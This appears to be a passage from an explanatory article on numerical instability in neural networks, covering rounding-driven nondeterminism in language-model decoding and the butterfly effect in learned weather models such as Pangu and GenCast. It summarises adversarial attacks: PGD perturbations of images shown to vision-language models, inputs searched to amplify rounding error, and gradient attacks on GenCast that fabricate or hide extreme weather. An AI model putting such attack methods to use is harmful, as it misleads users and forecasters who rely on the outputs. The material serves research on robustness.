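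A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the way it splits them depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. A change in either can alter the text a language model generates.

1. The order of additions changes, so the scores of the possible next tokens differ slightly.
2. At most steps one token is far ahead, and the program still chooses it.
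3. At some step two tokens are nearly tied, and the rounding difference reverses their order.
4. The program adds a different token to the text, and the model reads that token at every later step. From here on the two runs have different inputs, and the texts diverge.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, both had about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. The first two probabilities correspond to scores that differ by 0.125, the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, rounding one to the next number would be enough to turn a tie into a clear lead.

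A rounding error can change a word in a single step, whereas small differences in the atmosphere grow gradually. Longer texts are more likely to diverge. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a text of 1,000 tokens would diverge 63% of the time and a text of 10,000 tokens almost always.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, confirmed the role of near-ties by running the same models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format with more digits. With the small model TinyLlama, the texts diverged for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. The two best tokens had exactly the same BF16 score at the point of divergence in 30 cases, and the median gap was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in runs that agreed. The rounding error built up in earlier layers was similar in both groups, so it didn't determine which texts diverged.

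### A different text or a different answer

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 settings, which varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). All runs used the same prompts and greedy decoding. The table shows results for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A text counts as changed if any of the 12 runs differs from the others. FP32 is a 32-bit format with far more digits.

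| Model | Texts changed, BF16 | Texts changed, FP32 | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6% | 5.8% | 1.04 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 6.0% | 1.59 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 1.8% | 0.83 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 9.2% | 0.94 points |

The first two are reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. Their texts diverged early, after an average of 65 and 77 tokens, but their accuracy hardly changed. Many different texts lead to the same answer, and when two words are equally good, choosing one over the other is not a mistake.

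The paper's more striking figure, a variation in accuracy of up to 9%, comes from AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems. This is the standard deviation of the first model's accuracy across the 12 settings, and it amounts to fewer than three problems.

Accuracy can stay nearly constant even when many individual answers change. If 100 of the 500 problems in MATH500 switched at random between right and wrong from one setting to the next, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be only 1 percentage point. Measuring the effect on correctness therefore requires comparing answers problem by problem. Du and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and found that switching from BF16 to FP16 changed whether its final answer was correct for 19% of school mathematics problems. On programming tasks, the model produced the same text in both formats only 26.2% of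 the time, but the programs had the same test outcome 97.6% of the time.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) tested Soft Thinking, a method that feeds blends of tokens back into the model instead of single tokens, in batches of 8 and 16 prompts. Changing the batch size changed the answer for 21% of 256 problems, but the answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right for only 6.2%. When both runs received the same recorded blends, only 6% of the answers changed, so most of the divergence came from feeding the differences back. The model solved at most 30% of the problems in this setting, and one wrong answer often replaced another.

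These experiments support the claim about random perturbations more strongly than the tests on images or speech did. The rounding errors were not chosen to harm the model, yet they changed nearly every long text. The evidence on whether they affect the correctness of answers is more mixed and comes from fairly small models. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that rounding differences in the early layers either die out or grow rapidly, so the same hardware change can alter the response to one prompt but not another.

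### Repeatable is not the same as stable

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave identical results each time, but changing the batch size changed the result. A server's batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to a single user.

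Using the same order of additions for every batch size removes this variation. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software and one text with the fixed order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the fixed order makes matrix multiplication take about 20% longer and that results can still differ between types of GPU. Its method restricts the arithmetic further to make the results identical across GPU types.

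Using more digits also helps, but running a model entirely in FP32 doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to FP32 for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging texts below 3.4%. Du and colleagues recompute only the final scores in FP32, and only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 points, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

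Adding numbers in a fixed order produces the same rounding errors every time, so the output is repeatable. But two candidate tokens can still have nearly equal scores, and a typo or an extra space in the prompt can change which one the model picks.

### Models that also read images

Some language models accept pictures. An encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with the text. Because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, an ordinary norm can again measure the size of a change, and attackers can use the same gradient methods as for image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* used PGD to alter pictures shown to LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both models then answered fewer ordinary questions about the pictures correctly.

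*Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) connects such attacks with rounding. Its search doesn't aim at a particular wrong answer but looks for inputs that make the rounding errors in the model's calculations as large as possible. For a single operation f with Lipschitz constant L, rounding both the input x and the result with relative precision ε causes an error of at most about

Lε‖x‖ + ε‖f(x)‖.

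In BF16, ε is about 0.004. If L is 5 and both x and f(x) have norm 10, the error can reach 0.24, with 0.2 from rounding the input and 0.04 from rounding the output. An operation that is sensitive to its input therefore magnifies rounding errors, and an attacker can make these errors larger by choosing inputs that produce large values inside the model.

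## Weather forecasting

In the earlier cases, a slight change in the input usually left the correct answer the same or nearly so. The atmosphere, however, is chaotic, so two almost identical states develop into quite different weather within a couple of weeks, and a forecasting network that smoothed over small differences would be wrong.

### Two kinds of error growth

Forecasters never know the current state of the atmosphere exactly, and their errors grow. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that, for errors of today's usual size, the error variance doubles in about a day. Variance is a squared quantity, so the wind errors themselves double in about two days and would grow by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, over ten days. A correct ten-day forecast must therefore have a local Lipschitz constant of at least about 32.

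Very small errors grow much faster than this. If they did not, halving the initial error would always add two days to the useful forecast, and there would be no limit to how far ahead one could predict. Small errors start in thunderstorms and other regions of rising moist air, where they can completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread and, after about two weeks, affect even the largest weather systems. Selz and Craig reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this faster growth from small scales to large ones.

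Weather may be predictable only a limited time ahead if small errors double faster than large ones. Suppose an error's last doubling before the forecast becomes useless takes four days, the one before it two days, the one before that one day, and so on. The total, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds eight days, however many doublings there are. If this pattern held however small the error, an arbitrarily small change in the initial conditions could ruin an eight-day forecast, and the function from initial conditions to the correct forecast would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

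In Selz and Craig's physical simulations, the predictability limit was 12 to 13 days for their chosen error threshold. The faster error growth dominated only when the initial errors were about a tenth of today's.

### Forecasting one step at a time

A physical weather model solves the equations of air motion in short time steps, often of seconds or minutes. A learned model replaces the equations with a network F that makes much longer steps, usually of 6 to 24 hours:

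x(t + Δt) = F(x(t)).

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, a list of values for wind, temperature and other quantities on a global grid. Training typically uses about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each output back into the network.

Each step enlarges the existing error and adds a new one. If a step multiplies the error by 1.5 and adds 0.5 in the same direction, an initial error of 1 grows to 2, 3.5 and 5.75 over three steps. Without the added errors, it would be 3.375 after three steps.

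The added errors also make the network's inputs less like its training data. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) compared one-hour predictions with the true states. Experts could not tell the two apart by eye, but a network's internal representation separated them after a single step. Feeding predictions back into the network gave worse results than training a model to predict the later time directly.

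Pangu-Weather, a learned model from 2023, limits the number of steps in a forecast by using four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 56-hour forecast takes five steps (24 + 24 + 6 + 1 + 1) instead of the 56 it would take with the 1-hour network alone.

To test whether a forecasting network is unstable, one has to run it from two slightly different initial states and compare the two forecasts with each other. A forecast that differs from the real weather does not show instability, because the network's own errors could also cause the difference.

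### Tiny differences in Pangu and ICON

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made this comparison for Pangu and for ICON, a physical model. All forecasts started from 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America. The initial differences came from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, which estimates the uncertainty in its starting states by perturbing the observations. These differences have more spatial structure than white noise, but they count as random perturbations here because nobody chose them to exploit a weakness of Pangu.

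Selz and Craig used these differences at full size and at a thousandth of it. They measured the spread between forecasts by the difference kinetic energy (DKE),

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds at a pressure of 300 hPa, roughly 9 kilometres up. The table shows how much the globally averaged DKE grew in three days. The ICON figures are approximate because they follow from reported ratios between the two models.

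| Initial differences | Pangu | ICON |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 2.3 times | about 4 times |
| One thousandth | 3.1 times | about 300,000 times |

With full-size initial differences, the models broadly agreed, although Pangu's spread fell on the first day and then grew by a factor of about 2.2 a day, compared with 1.7 in ICON. When the initial differences were a thousand times smaller, Pangu's growth hardly changed, and its difference kinetic energy (DKE) ended five orders of magnitude too low. After three days, Pangu's wind differences were still about 860 times smaller than with full-size initial differences, while ICON's were only a few times smaller.

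The locations of the differences also varied between the two models. The correlation between their maps was 0.56 for full-size differences but only 0.05 or 0.06 for tiny ones, depending on ICON's resolution.

Pangu's forecasts were still slightly more accurate than ICON's in this test. Like the functions S and U in the opening section, the two models had similar accuracy but different sensitivity, though here the network responded too little to perturbations.

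ICON stands in for the real atmosphere, because the real atmosphere cannot be rerun. The version with 2.5-kilometre grid spacing, which simulates large thunderstorms directly, produced about four times the DKE of the 20-kilometre version. This fourfold uncertainty is small compared with a gap of five orders of magnitude. A more serious limitation is that all the forecasts started on the same date, although the global averages cover many kinds of weather.

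### Newer models and noise from the processor

In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six learned models, starting on the same date. They also varied the size of the initial differences to see whether each model implied a limit to prediction. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a network only for smaller processes. GenCast uses random numbers to produce a range of possible forecasts, so Selz and Craig kept those numbers fixed.

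| Model | Fast initial growth | Effect of using a CPU instead of a GPU | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu | no | none | none |
| Aurora | no | not tested | none |
| FourCastNet | weak | fast growth disappeared | unclear |
| NeuralGCM | yes | fast growth disappeared | about 17 days |
| GraphCast | yes | DKE about five times lower | about 15 days |
| GenCast | weak | not tested | unclear |

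In the newer models, the fast growth came from numerical noise spread across the map, although it makes them look more realistic at first sight. The noise was probably GPU rounding errors like those in language models, which can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. In ICON, the growth followed the rain, and the difference kinetic energy (DKE) rose by about five orders of magnitude within 12 hours at the highest resolution. The noise in the newer models had little practical effect because today's uncertainty in the starting state is far larger.

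*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about four recent models that produce a range of forecasts. Errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid initial growth of very small errors.

### Why learned models miss the fast growth

Selz and Craig blame the training data. ERA5 itself differs from the true atmosphere by about as much as the full-size differences in their tests, so it contains no examples of how a difference a thousand times smaller grows. Most of the models are also trained to minimise an average error. When the data leave several outcomes possible, the prediction with the lowest average error is close to the average of those outcomes, which changes little when the input changes.

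Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give more weight to gaps in the training data in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. ERA5 only partly records small, fast processes, and most networks are trained on it at intervals of a few hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation on the Lorenz 96 system, a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but missed the fast error growth. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables at the shortest interval reproduced the error growth closely, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

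These networks also minimised average squared error, so that goal alone does not prevent fast growth. But the two explanations overlap, because a network has several possible outcomes to average over only when variables are missing from the data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran Pangu's four networks separately, which earlier tests had not done with the shortest-step networks. With 24-hour steps, the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and tiny differences grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, tiny differences grew rapidly, somewhat as in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour network runs 24 times as often, so its accumulated errors might cause part of the growth. In the Lorenz tests, shorter steps alone had little effect when the fast variables were missing, which suggests that accumulated errors are not the full explanation. They do not claim that the 1-hour network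 reproduces the real butterfly effect, and they note that it generates too much variation at the smallest scales.

Another of their experiments shows how far learned models can depart from physics. Networks trained to predict past weather from present weather gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physical simulation run backwards quickly fails because friction and the mixing of heat make small irregularities grow explosively.

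Learned models miss the butterfly effect, but this may do little harm to everyday forecasts. Errors in current starting states are so large that they grow more slowly, and learned models reproduce this slower growth fairly well. Selz and Craig suggest that small-scale errors may matter more in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent.

### False storms from altered weather data

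*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes attacks on GenCast designed to make it predict extreme weather at a chosen place and time, or to hide a real event.

GenCast, a diffusion model, predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current state and the one 12 hours earlier. It produces each new state in about 40 steps. Computing gradients through all of these steps would take too much memory and time, so the attack approximates the gradients using two steps at randomly drawn noise levels. It adjusts both input states over 50 rounds, for example to raise the lowest predicted wind speed in an area around London. After each round, it rescales the perturbation so that the changes to each weather variable average zero and have a standard deviation below a limit.

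According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. In the experiments, noise is added directly to the prepared grid of weather data, across the whole globe. The percentage is the strength of that noise relative to the usual error of a short forecast, not the share of readings altered. The 0.1% in the tests by Selz and Craig is a fraction of a different estimate of uncertainty, so the two figures are not comparable.

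Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 large population centres and a random time in 2022 for each, then altered the data from two days before that time. A change counted as extreme if it exceeded a threshold based on the largest departures from normal weather in each year.

| Forecast variable | Noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at 0.25% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
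| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | below 0.05% | +221 mm |

A sustained wind of 30.7 metres per second is close to hurricane strength. The attack also hid real disasters when it altered the data two and a half days before their peak. In the forecasts, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region and moved the path of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, attempts to detect the altered data succeeded less than 3.1% of the time.

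These results assume an attacker who knows the network's weights, which is realistic for models with public weights. Perturbing the forecast through real satellite readings would be harder, because the forecasting centre first combines those readings with many other observations. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents another targeted attack, which keeps its changes realistic by limiting them at different scales of the weather data.

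### Random differences and searched ones

Imgrund and colleagues compared their attack with two others, neither of which reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the noise limit, so the pattern of the perturbation clearly matters. However, they did not compare it with random noise of the same size, and the failure of weaker attacks does not show what effect such noise would have.

Indirect evidence suggests that random noise of this strength would rarely have the same effect. GenCast produces accurate forecasts from weather data that already contain much larger errors. In the 2026 test by Selz and Craig, tiny, unoptimised differences grew only weakly in GenCast, and the only fast growth came from numerical noise.

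A model can be insensitive to random differences and very sensitive to a few chosen ones. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 independent directions of input change. It multiplies changes in one direction by 100 and leaves the size of the others as it was. An attacker who uses the first direction gets a hundredfold increase. The typical growth of a random perturbation is only

√((100² + 9,999 × 1²)/10,000) ≈ 1.4.

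The √d law for classifiers has the same cause. An attacker can search many directions in a weather grid, since each state in the attack on GenCast has more than 5 million values.

How the output is measured also matters, because a global average could miss a false storm. Selz and Craig averaged over the globe, while the attack targets one place. If the wind changed by 30.7 m/s at just one of the grid's 65,160 points, and all points counted equally, the average squared change would be the same as if the wind changed by 0.12 m/s everywhere.

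### When the right answer is sensitive

For a chaotic system, a large response to a small change is not enough to call a network unstable. The network's response has to be compared with that of the system it predicts. If G is the true development of the atmosphere over the same period as the forecast F, then for a perturbation r one should compare

F(x + r) − F(x) with G(x + r) − G(x).

If the first difference is much larger than the second, the network has added instability of its own. If it is much smaller, the network is too insensitive, though a low Lipschitz constant would make this look like desirable stability. If the two are equally large but point in different directions, the network has the right amount of sensitivity but predicts the wrong change.

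With ICON standing in for G, Pangu is too insensitive to tiny random differences by this standard. The attack on GenCast is harder to judge because Imgrund and colleagues attacked only that model. If a physical model started from the same altered data also produced the storm, the weather itself would be sensitive to those changes; otherwise, the storm would be the network's error.

Some of the results point to an error. The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave produced temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which Imgrund and colleagues themselves call unnatural. Such a slight change in the real atmosphere seems unlikely to have cooled the region that much in two and a half days.

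A fair comparison also requires searching for the worst perturbation of the physical model, as with classical methods in imaging. ECMWF already does something similar when it adds "singular vectors", the patterns of error that grow fastest on large scales, to the starting states of its forecasts. Selz and Craig report that most learned models seem to reproduce this growth, so some sensitivity to chosen patterns is correct.
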